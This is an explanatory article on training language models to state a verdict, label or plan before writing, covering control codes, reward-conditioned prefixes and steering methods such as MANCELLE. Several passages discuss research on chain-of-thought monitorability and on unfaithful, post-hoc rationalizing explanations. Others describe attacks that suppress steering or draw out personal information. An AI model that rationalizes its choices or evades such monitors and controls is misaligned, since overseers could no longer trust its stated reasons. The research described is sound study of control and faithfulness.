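# Training language models to state a decision before they generate text

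## What it means for a model to decide before it writes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in small steps, and ordinarily no single step records what kind of text will follow. A chatbot that ends up refusing a request might start with "Unfortunately" or "I understand that", and the reader learns of the refusal as the sentence continues. Several training methods make the output begin with an explicit choice, such as a verdict, a style label, a marker for "refuse" or "respond", or a short plan, and train the model to write text that fits that choice. Researchers disagree about whether this makes models easier to control and understand or mostly produces justifications for a conclusion already stated. Because "deciding" can mean several different things, understanding the disagreement requires a fairly exact picture of how generation works.

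### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Decision tokens affect later text only because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

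Developers can change the probabilities by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at temperatures close to zero, the sampler picks the top candidate almost every time.

The vocabulary can also include special tokens, which don't stand for ordinary words. Developers add them for purposes such as marking where the user's message begins. The network scores them with the same softmax as every other token, so a special token that means "this review will be positive" has a probability, just as "the" does.

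The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large amount of web text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model the same way on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. This stage suits teaching a decision token, because the developer can put the token at the front of each example response and the model learns to predict it like any other. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen kind more likely. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer. The model writes its own attempts, a checker or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts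 more probable. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the final answer.

### Separating the choice from the text

Call the prompt x, the choice c and the text y. The chain rule of probability gives

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

Given a prompt, the probability of a choice and a text together is the probability of the choice given the prompt, times the probability of the text given both the prompt and the choice. This holds for any joint distribution. Systems differ in where the choice comes from.

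Sometimes a person supplies the decision c. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on text with labels in front, so that a user could ask for a product review and specify its star rating. Only p(y | x, c) matters there, because the model doesn't choose the label. In other systems, the model samples c from its own softmax and then continues writing. In a mixed arrangement, the model computes p(c | x), but a developer's rule overrides the draw. In *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), for example, a refusal token appears whenever its probability exceeds a threshold that the user sets. Once the token is in place, the network receives the same input however the token was chosen.

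The chain rule also allows the other order, p(y | x) p(c | x, y), with the text first and the verdict last. The two orders describe the same joint distribution for an ideal model, but they can give different distributions for a real network. The network performs only a limited amount of computation before each token, and a verdict at the end can draw on everything written before it.

### A reviewer that is positive 60 percent of the time

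*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives film reviews as an example. An ordinary model trained on a mixture of positive and negative reviews can generate both kinds well without ever explicitly deciding which kind it is writing. Whether a review is positive or negative emerges from the words the model generates.

Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of the reviews are positive, and that the word "tedious" appears in the opening sentence of 1 percent of positive reviews and 9 percent of negative ones. Before the opening sentence, the chance that the review will be positive is 60 percent. Once the sampler has drawn "tedious", the chance falls to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.036), or about 14 percent. The random draw of one adjective has largely determined whether the review will be positive. Fleuret sees two practical drawbacks in this. The network must keep inferring from its own words what sort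 of review it is writing, which takes capacity, and a few mistaken or ambiguous tokens can send it off track.

Now let a developer put a "positive" or "negative" token in front of every training review and train again. If training is perfect, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, and after that token it writes reviews exactly as they occur among the positive ones. Delete the tokens from its output and what remains is

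p(y | x) = 0.6 p(y | x, positive) + 0.4 p(y | x, negative)

which is the mixture the ordinary model was already producing. Nobody handed a stack of reviews could work out which of the two models wrote them. (This assumes a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 on the verdict alone would move the split from 60/40 to about 69/31.)

So the explicit verdict makes the model's decision easier to measure and control, though in the ideal case it does not improve the reviews or shift their balance. The verdict carries 0.97 bits of information (−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4), slightly less than a fair coin toss. A developer can read the 0.6 from the softmax after one run of the network. With the ordinary model, the developer would have to generate and sort many reviews, and even a hundred would leave a standard error of about five percentage points. The developer can also insert the "negative" token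 to get a negative review on the first attempt, where the ordinary model would need two and a half attempts on average. Applying a threshold is cruder than reading the probability or inserting a token, because it removes the 60/40 mixture. With a threshold of 0.7 this reviewer never emits "positive", and with a threshold of 0.5 it always does.

Putting a token at the front does not guarantee any of this. Suppose the developer had labelled the training reviews "heads" or "tails" by tossing a coin. The model would learn to emit each label half the time, so the token would have one bit of entropy, but p(y | x, c) would equal p(y | x). The token would look just like a verdict from the outside, but it would share no information with the text, and forcing either label would not change the distribution of the text.

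*Latent Normalizing Flows for Discrete Sequences* (2019) describes earlier text models in which something close to this happened. Each model had a hidden code meant to summarize the sentence, but the part that wrote the text was strong enough to do without it, and the code ended up holding almost no information. The film reviewer example gives some reason to expect a similar problem. Using the verdict can reduce the model's prediction error by at most 0.97 bits over a whole review, or about 0.003 bits per token for a review of 300 tokens. That incentive is weak, but it may still be enough. Jain and colleagues report that their model quickly learned to refuse after a refusal token, though they caution that the association "is not guaranteed".

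### Announced, governing, already made

The coin-toss label is a choice that the model writes down but that has no effect on the text that follows. The reverse also occurs, when a value inside the model affects the text but no token displays it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels, and found that one of its 4,096 internal units tracked sentiment. Using that unit alone, they could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3 percent accuracy. When they held the unit at a positive value, the model wrote praise, and when they held it at a negative value, it wrote complaints, though these sometimes included a positive sentence. The unit's value normally changes as the text goes along, so it resembles a running estimate more than a decision made once.

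Two tools help researchers look for such levers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the next token. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, build one by recording activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. They average these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

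w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The closer a new activation vector points to the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Activation steering uses the same direction to intervene. Cox and colleagues replace the activation a at each later token with a + αw, where α sets the strength and sign of the push, and check whether the final answer flips. For comparison, they also push along random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, because any large enough disturbance damages the output, and a model reduced to guessing between two answers will flip about half the time. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so steering or a similar intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

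A model has decided before it writes if its choice is almost fixed by the time the prompt ends. Suppose two models review films, and each is positive 60 percent of the time. The opinionated reviewer gives each film either a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of a positive review, and favours about 60 percent of films. Someone who could read its internal state at the end of the prompt would learn only 0.08 bits from the token that states the verdict. The undecided reviewer gives every film a 60 percent chance, so its verdict is decided only when that token is randomly drawn.

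Readers cannot tell the two reviewers apart film by film from transcripts alone, and the task gets harder when the verdict comes after some reasoning. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, "commitment is not a token". The position of a visible answer shows when the model announced its preference, which may have become stable much earlier.

### Three tests

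Controllability is the degree to which changing the stated choice changes the text as intended. Researchers can measure it by forcing the "positive" token on a set of prompts, forcing "negative" on the same prompts, and having a judge who cannot see the tokens classify the reviews. The share of reviews judged positive under the "positive" token, minus the share under "negative", is 1 if control is perfect and 0 if the token has no effect. Adherence, meaning how often the text matches the token that the model picked for itself, can mislead because both may follow from the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains notes by a viewer who loathed the film, the model could emit "negative" and write a hostile review based entirely on the notes. Forcing "positive" with the same notes would reveal this, because the review would still be hostile.

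Monitorability concerns what an observer can predict or detect from what the model exposes. To test it here, the experimenter shows the verdict token to one monitor, withholds it from another, and compares their predictions. A monitor without the token can be right 60 percent of the time by always guessing "positive", and a reliable token raises that to nearly 100 percent. Safety research deals with more serious behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the question is whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. A token can pass the monitorability test and still fail the test of control, as with the loathed film, where token and text agree because both follow from the notes.

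A stated reason or choice is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by changing one factor in the prompt and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. For example, if swapping the director's name flips a review's verdict but the new review talks only about pacing, the explanation is unfaithful. It is also unfaithful if the review dwells on the director when the swap made no difference. *RFEval* (2026) instead adds a counterfactual argument to the reasoning and checks whether the later reasoning or the answer changes. It also requires the model's stance to stay consistent from reasoning to answer.

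Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a looser criterion: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, such as a patient whose record differs in one or two features. This brings faithfulness close to monitorability, though the two can diverge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which discusses verbal descriptions of a network's internal states, points out that a description may let someone reconstruct a state perfectly and still be wrong about what that state does. This objection applies less to Mayne and colleagues' test, which is based on predictions about altered inputs, but useful predictions still do not establish that the stated reason produced the behaviour.

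People who disagree about early commitment mostly disagree about which of these properties it provides and which it sacrifices. Its defenders say it helps with control and monitoring, because a developer can read the probability of a decision and change the choice before any text exists. Critics reply that reasons written after a verdict may have played no part in producing it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that when steering changed a reasoning model's decision, the chain of thought often rationalized the change. But those models had not stated a verdict first, so a defender can answer that putting the reasoning first does not guarantee faithful reasons either, and that an early verdict would at least make the choice visible. Mayne and colleagues' results also complicate the critics' case, because the explanations they tested helped other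 models predict behaviour, although 5 to 15 percent of them were highly misleading. The defence is weaker on tasks where reasoning improves the answer. On a logical deduction task that Cox and colleagues used, the model Gemma 2 9B got 65 percent of answers right when it answered at once and 90 percent when it reasoned first. If it had been required to state a verdict first, about a third of its verdicts would presumably have been wrong, and it would have gone on to argue for them.

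## Control codes and labelled pretraining data

The simplest way to fix a choice before the text is generated is to have a person make it. A control code is a label that a user or developer places before the text. The model learns what the label means by training on documents that carry it. This mainly changes the training data, so the network and the training objective can stay much the same.

### Politeness tags in translation

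English "you" can become either the familiar "du" or the polite "Sie" in German, and the English sentence often doesn't show which one fits. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) added a token for "polite" or "informal" to the end of the English sentence, so that the translation model read it before writing any German. They labelled the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles using rules based on pronouns and verb forms. About 0.48 million pairs were labelled polite and 1.09 million informal, and the rest were neutral. In each pass through the data, only about half of the polite and informal sentences carried their token, which kept the model usable without one. About half of the neutral sentences carried a random token, which taught the model to ignore it where the German addresses nobody.

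For 2,000 test sentences containing "you" or a related form, the model produced 1,728 polite translations under the polite tag and 28 under the informal tag. The controllability measure described earlier (the share under one label minus the share under the other) is therefore 0.864 − 0.014 = 0.85. Matching the tag to the human translator's choice also raised BLEU, which measures translation quality by overlap with a human translation, from 20.7 with no tag to 23.9. BLEU was 17.9 when every sentence carried the polite tag.

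However, the model sometimes did not follow the tag. It translated "You foolish boy" in the familiar form even under the polite tag, which Sennrich and colleagues attribute to "foolish" and "boy" both being unlikely in polite speech. Other words in the input can therefore outweigh the tag.

### Labels taken from the web

Keskar and colleagues applied the method to a general language model, CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters. Its training loss is the usual one, with the code c added to what the model conditions on:

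L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

The developers had 140 gigabytes of text to label, so they used structure the text already had. Roughly 50 codes name the text's sources, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and individual Reddit forums, including "Horror" for a forum of scary stories. For general web pages, the code is the page's address. The developers cut the text into pieces of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code at the start of every piece, so no training text was far from its label.

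Given the opening "A knife", CTRL continues with a stabbing under "Horror" and with a satisfied customer under "Reviews". Web addresses allow finer control. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year in it. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. They also ran the model backwards, using Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to have produced a given sentence:

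p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

This ranking of sources could help someone study what a model has learned from each one, but small changes to the text can alter it. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" moved a forum for unpopular opinions from third place to first.

*CTRL* demonstrates control with sample outputs but doesn't report how often the model follows its codes. Training took about two weeks on 256 TPU cores. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, object that this approach fixes the codes upfront and requires training a very large model around them. They instead leave an existing model's weights unchanged and use a small attribute classifier to adjust its activations during generation. They report that this method matched and often beat CTRL on relevance and fluency.

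CTRL also needs a control code every time it generates text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement with a method called MeCo. For the first 90 percent of training, each document follows a line giving its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10 percent, the model trains on plain documents. When the test questions came without labels, a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for standard training and 56.7 for the full method. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the average that MeCo reached with 160 billion. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration, though they argue that the variance is low.

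The domain still works as a control afterwards. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the model got 60.9 percent right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 percent with no address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The effect was smaller when the prompt already contained examples, where invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com raised the ten-benchmark average by only half a point. Putting Wikipedia's address first also made generated text less toxic, even for a model with standard training, though the effect was larger with MeCo.

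Gao and colleagues also replaced every domain with a random string, and the benchmark average stayed at 56.7. So the training benefit comes from knowing which documents belong together, not from the label's wording. The coin-toss label, by contrast, looks meaningful but groups unrelated texts. Wording probably does matter for steering, though. An invented address presumably works because the model has learned what words like "fact" and "quiz" usually mean in addresses, and a user could not invent a useful random string.

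### A tag that warns

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label as a warning instead of a request. They scored web text for harmfulness with classifiers and inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in each segment classified as unsafe. The number of insertions was 5 percent of the segment's length, so a flagged segment of 1,000 tokens would contain about 50 copies. Safe text contained none. A well-trained model should therefore give the token a probability of about 5 percent at each step when the text clearly belongs to a flagged segment, and close to zero elsewhere. That probability can serve as a running estimate of how harmful the text is becoming, even if the token never appears in the output.

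Safe Beam Search uses this estimate during generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and retains the k most probable results. Before that last step, Safe Beam Search runs the model one token ahead from every extended text to compute the probability of the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the k most probable of the rest. The rule is relative, so it discards half of the candidates even when all are harmless or all are harmful. It also requires extra computation, because the model must look ahead from candidates that ordinary beam search would have dropped.

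Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter models on school mathematics, a harmless task that tends to weaken safety training, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8 percent for a model pretrained on raw web text and 8.4 percent for one given all their safety measures, including the tag. Much of that improvement did not depend on the tag, since rewriting harmful pages and adding refusals and moral-education texts lowered the rate to 20.0 percent without it. When the tag appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 percent, which they take as evidence that labels need to come early. But that model had standard pretraining, so it seems to have lacked the rewritten data as well as the early tags. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions modest effects on helpfulness, but its results section reports no such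 effect on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

### Why later text can outweigh a label

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the weakness of ordinary context with a training corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to infer the source f from the text so far:

p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = Σ_f p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, f) p(f | x₍<ₜ₎)

The last factor is the model's running estimate of the source, and whoever writes the context controls it. A few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. If the model receives f as an input, that factor drops out of the formula.

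In theory, a CTRL-style prefix achieves the same thing, but a real network learns to treat the prefix as strong evidence rather than as a certainty. Suppose that a "Wikipedia" label makes Wikipedia 99 times as likely as Reddit, and that each Reddit-like sentence is ten times as likely to come from Reddit. After two such sentences the odds are 99 to 100, so the text has cancelled out the label. Training does little to prevent this, because labels and text nearly always agree in the data. As a document gets longer, its text reveals more about its source, so the model gains less from using the label at the top. A user can also type something that looks like a label.

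A separate channel stops later text from imitating or altering the label, but it does not by itself make the model use the label, so Castillo and colleagues also had to change the training data.

### MANCELLE: features in a separate channel

Their models, MANCELLE-3B and the smaller MANCELLE-400M, replace source labels with descriptions of what the next stretch of text contains. The descriptions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as financial vocabulary. Castillo and colleagues cut their training text into 128-token segments, ran each one through Google's Gemma 3 4B, and recorded which of 65,536 features it activated. They discarded features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, which left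 16,261. Then they merged near-synonyms and related features and selected the groups that best covered the corpus. For MANCELLE-3B, this produced 844 conditioning units covering 7,208 of the original features. The training signal for each segment lists up to 48 units that are present and up to 48 that are absent, often about a dozen of each.

An encoder with 27 layers processes these units, and a decoder of the same size generates the text. Cross-attention gives every decoder layer access to the encoder's output. The decoder passes no information back to the encoder, so the generated text cannot change how the encoder represents the instruction.

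To make the decoder rely on this channel, Castillo and colleagues compute the features from the very segment that the model is about to predict. The features deliberately leak information about the answer. If C is the context, Y the next segment and F the features, a model that ignores the channel cannot push its expected loss per segment below H(Y | C), the uncertainty that remains given the context. A model that reads the channel can get down to H(Y | C, F). The difference is

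I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

which is the information that the features carry beyond the context. This signal can carry far more than the film reviewer's single verdict, and it comes with every segment. To widen the gap further, they cut the documents at 15 percent of segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so that the preceding text became a bad guide to what followed. In a comparison at the 400M scale, this splicing raised steerability at full strength by 12.2 percent without affecting fluency.

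At generation time there is no future segment to extract features from. The model therefore also learns to predict them, through an auxiliary loss with a small weight:

L = L_text + 0.1 L_features

The second term trains an extra output layer to predict how likely each of the 844 units is to be active in the next segment. After finishing a segment, the model treats the highest-scoring units as present and the lowest-scoring as absent, passes these choices to the encoder, and writes the next segment to match. Castillo and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In chat, the segments are shorter, and the model chooses units again roughly every two sentences. The predictions add no information to the context, so they do not make the model better at predicting text. They are useful because a developer can replace them before the model writes the segment.

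The decoder can follow the channel closely. An older checkpoint scored 92 percent on the MMLU knowledge test when Castillo and colleagues gave it features computed from text that included the correct answers. The final model scores 35 percent when it chooses its own features.

### How well the steering works

To steer MANCELLE-3B towards a concept, the experimenters blend its predicted features with a set of features for that concept, derived from either example texts or a one-sentence description. They tested 100 concepts, each with ten unrelated instructions, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are much stronger models, trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for MANCELLE-3B.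 The last column gives the share of the concept score that remained after an automated search for added instructions that would suppress the concept. This search covered 50 of the concepts.

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Concept kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, features from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |
| MANCELLE-3B, features from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% |
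| Pythia-2.8B, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 76% |
| Pythia-2.8B, prompt plus training on steered replies | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 19% |

Without an attack, MANCELLE-3B steers about as strongly as prompting does on the better models, but its text is less fluent. Its advantage appears under attack. Activation steering on Pythia reached a concept score of 1.11, but its fluency score was 0.03 and the text was unreadable.

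The fourth row of the table complicates the case for a separate channel. Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia on the same kind of steered conversations they had used for MANCELLE-3B, but with the concept written into the prompt as ordinary tokens. Pythia steered more strongly than MANCELLE-3B, and its concept score was still higher after the search for suppressing instructions, at 1.41 against 1.23. They point out that the comparison favours Pythia because it received instructions in the same form in training and testing. Pythia did worse under stronger attacks. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning removed 21 of 47 successfully steered concepts from Pythia, but only 2 of 37 from MANCELLE-3B. When the attacker could optimize the input vectors directly, Pythia kept 33 percent of its concept score, compared with 81 percent for MANCELLE-3B.

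These results are better evidence for the whole recipe than for the separate channel alone. Pythia received the steering instructions only after pretraining, whereas MANCELLE-3B had features throughout. At 400 million parameters, the controls were decoder-only models trained on the same data in the same way, but without the features. MANCELLE-400M was clearly better at steering, with a concept score of at least 1.25 after every attack on its inputs, compared with at most 0.93 for the controls. Neither comparison includes a model that receives the same features as ordinary tokens from the start of pretraining, so one cannot tell how much of the robustness comes from the separate channel and how much from early, repeated labelling.

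### What the steering costs

At 3 billion parameters, MANCELLE scores slightly below Pythia on a combined capability measure, 0.317 against 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeating their data almost ten times. The gap is wider in the controlled comparison, where MANCELLE-400M scores 0.154 and an ordinary model with nearly the same number of parameters scores 0.221. Labelling also adds to the compute required. It took 5 to 10 percent of the compute budget for the 3B model, and would take about half as much compute as pretraining if no documents were repeated. The automated judge may underrate fluency slightly, since human annotators gave the top score of 2 to 73 of 126 replies that it rated 1. It could be underrating every model, however, so this doesn't close the gap with Qwen.

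Control is also coarse. On a strength scale from 0 to 6, the average concept score is 0.27 with no steering, only 0.37 at strength 3, and 1.31 at strength 6. At full strength, the model can follow the steering but fail to answer sensibly. When steered towards loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it described the beef as a high-risk trading asset with "high liquidity premiums". A description that asks for no mention of a topic can steer the model towards it, because the description retrieves features related to that topic. Reversing those features works much better.

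The protection has limits. Attackers who can write to the model's internal activations weaken its steering about as much as they weaken conventional methods. Self-conditioning may also leave the model open to attack. The attacks on the inputs were run at full strength, where the requested concept fixes the features of the reply, so they test a choice imposed from outside. When the model chooses the features itself, it predicts them from the text so far, so they again depend on that text through p(f | x₍<ₜ₎). Misleading text could then produce misleading features, which the decoder would follow. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they expect such an attack to require access to the model's internals.

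## Prefixes that ask for a high reward

A reward-conditioned prefix gives a text's score on some measure of quality, so a user can ask for good text without describing it. In contrast, a CTRL label names the text's source, and MANCELLE's features describe the text's content.

The developer scores every text in a collection using human ratings, a classifier, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human ratings. The developer then puts each text's score in front of it as a prefix, such as a special token for "5 out of 5", and trains the model on the whole collection, including the low-scoring texts. At test time, the user supplies the prefix for the highest score and the model continues from it.

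Bayes' rule gives the behaviour of a perfectly trained model. For a prompt x, a text y and a requested score R,

p(y | x, R) = p(y | x) p(R | x, y) / p(R | x)

The model reweights the texts it would have written without the prefix by how likely each one is to earn the requested score R. If the text alone determines the score, p(R | x, y) is 1 for texts that score R and 0 for all others. Asking for 5 out of 5 then gives the original mixture without the texts that scored below 5. A developer could get the same result by training only on texts that scored 5, so in the ideal case the prefix is no better than filtering. The argument for the prefix is that real networks have limited data. A model can still learn grammar and facts from bad texts, and the prefix lets it do so without imitating them later.

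### From games to text

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a program usually learns to predict how much reward an action will bring. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which makes the desired reward an input and trains the program to predict the action. This needs only ordinary supervised training on recorded behaviour.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a language-model architecture to this problem. They wrote each recorded game as a sequence of returns, states and actions, where the return at step t is the reward still to come:

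R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

If a game is worth 10 points in total and the first move earns 3, the model's input includes a 10 before that move and a 7 after it. At test time the user sets the first number, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

One test of the Decision Transformer required an agent to pick up a key in one room and use it two rooms later. The training data were 10,000 playthroughs with random moves, and random play succeeds 3.1 percent of the time. When the prefix asked for success, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. A model that simply imitated the successful playthroughs reached 95.1 percent, about the same, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. The prefix mattered more when data were scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1 percent of the usual data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player scores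 100. Imitating only the best tenth of the data scored 28.5, and imitating all of it scored 138.9. But on Qbert, another Atari game, plain imitation did slightly better than the Decision Transformer.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version that predicts its own return. Its estimate of success changed during play depending on whether the agent picked up the key. Such a prefix can therefore serve as a forecast as well as a request. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes later variants that condition on other things, such as future states or example playthroughs.

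### Quark: sample, score, train

A fixed collection limits the method, because Bayes' rule can only reweight texts that the data make possible. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by adding new data from the model as it improves. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts, and a reward function scores them. The program sorts all the continuations by score and divides them into K equal groups, or quantiles, each with its own token from r₁ (worst) to r_K (best). The model trains on samples from every quantile, with the quantile's token in front of each sample. It then writes new continuations after the token r_K. The program adds these to the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

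The training objective, which the model maximizes, is

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎, r_k) )

averaged over the quantiles and their samples. The first term rewards the model for predicting text that fits its token. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the new model p_θ with the original p₀ at every token, and β sets its strength (0.05 by default). Without a penalty of this kind, a model can drift into odd text that happens to score well.

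Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic, with five quantiles and Google's Perspective API as the scorer. When they generated 25 continuations for each test prompt, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0 percent to 3.5 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark's text was also more fluent than PPO's. The same API supplied the training reward and the test result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that scorer. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 7 percent. When they compared Quark with PPO on the same kind of prompt, they judged each less toxic than the other in 12 percent of comparisons.

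Training on the top quantile alone lowered the toxicity rate further, from 3.5 to 1.4 percent on validation prompts, but made the text much more repetitive and less fluent. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The poorly scoring samples seem to have helped here, as the argument against filtering predicts.

The tokens controlled toxicity, which fell steadily from the worst token to the best. A developer could delete the embeddings of the worst tokens before releasing the model, so that nobody could request them. But the prompt could outweigh the token. In an experiment on sentiment, a Quark model trained to be positive wrote positive continuations 95 percent of the time after neutral prompts, but only 47 percent after negative ones.

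SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2023, uses several scores, whereas Quark uses a single scale from worst to best. One language model learns to predict human ratings of attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity, then labels the training conversations with its predictions. A second model trains on those conversations with the predicted ratings in its input. A user can then ask for high quality and little humour, for example.

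### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

All of these language methods start from a model that has already learned to imitate web text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced scores from the start of pretraining. Its method, called conditional training, scores each sentence or line of code and puts a "good" token in front of it if the score reaches a threshold and a "bad" token otherwise. Labelling individual sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

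The models were small, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. There were three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering drops documents with a low average score.
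- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in badly scoring segments.
- Reward-weighted regression gives high-scoring segments more weight in the loss.
- Advantage-weighted regression also gives them more weight, but first subtracts the score that the model expected.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of generated text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Filtering was best or second best at reducing unwanted text on every task. On personal information and Python style, however, it moved the model's predictions furthest from GPT-3's, and Korbak and colleagues used this distance as a rough measure of lost capability. The two weighted methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and still made the model considerably less capable. Unlikelihood training worked well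 on toxicity but improved Python style only a little.

Conditional training reduced capability only a little in ordinary language. It slightly beat standard pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and it came closest to it on a set of language-understanding tasks. Its samples were somewhat less varied. The drop in capability was clearer in programming, where all the methods that used scores solved fewer problems than standard pretraining, and only filtering caught up when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The case for keeping bad text therefore depends on the task. Korbak conjectures in the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) that part of the measured drop is an artefact, because the GPT-3 text used for comparison lacked the special tokens that the model had learned to expect.

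Starting early helped. On personal information, conditional training throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013. Models that switched to training with feedback halfway through scored 0.0018, and those that switched for the last tenth scored 0.0023. The early model also leaked less when another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information. After ten rounds, it leaked about as much as the late-trained model did after one. Still, the scores worsened with each round and had not levelled off by the tenth.

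The training loss covers the labels as well as the text, so these models also learn to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. During generation, they would then write "good" and "bad" tokens themselves unless stopped. According to the thesis, Korbak prevented this on two of the tasks by starting with "good" and then setting the probability of both tokens to zero. This let the developer choose the label, but it also removed a possible warning signal like the running estimate of harm in *Safety Pretraining*.

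### When a high score comes from luck

So far the score has depended only on the text. Conditioning on a score can go badly wrong when it also depends on chance. Suppose that a quiz gives 1 point for "I don't know", 10 points for a correct guess and −5 for a wrong one, and that the model's guesses on some type of question are right one time in ten. Guessing has an expected value of

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

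so the model should say "I don't know". Suppose also that the training data contain equal numbers of guesses and abstentions. If the user asks for a score of 10,

p(guess | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Given a prefix of 10, the model always guesses, because every reward of 10 in its data followed a guess. The data also includes wrong guesses, but they have a different prefix. The model's average reward is −3.5. More data would not help, since a perfect model would also guess.

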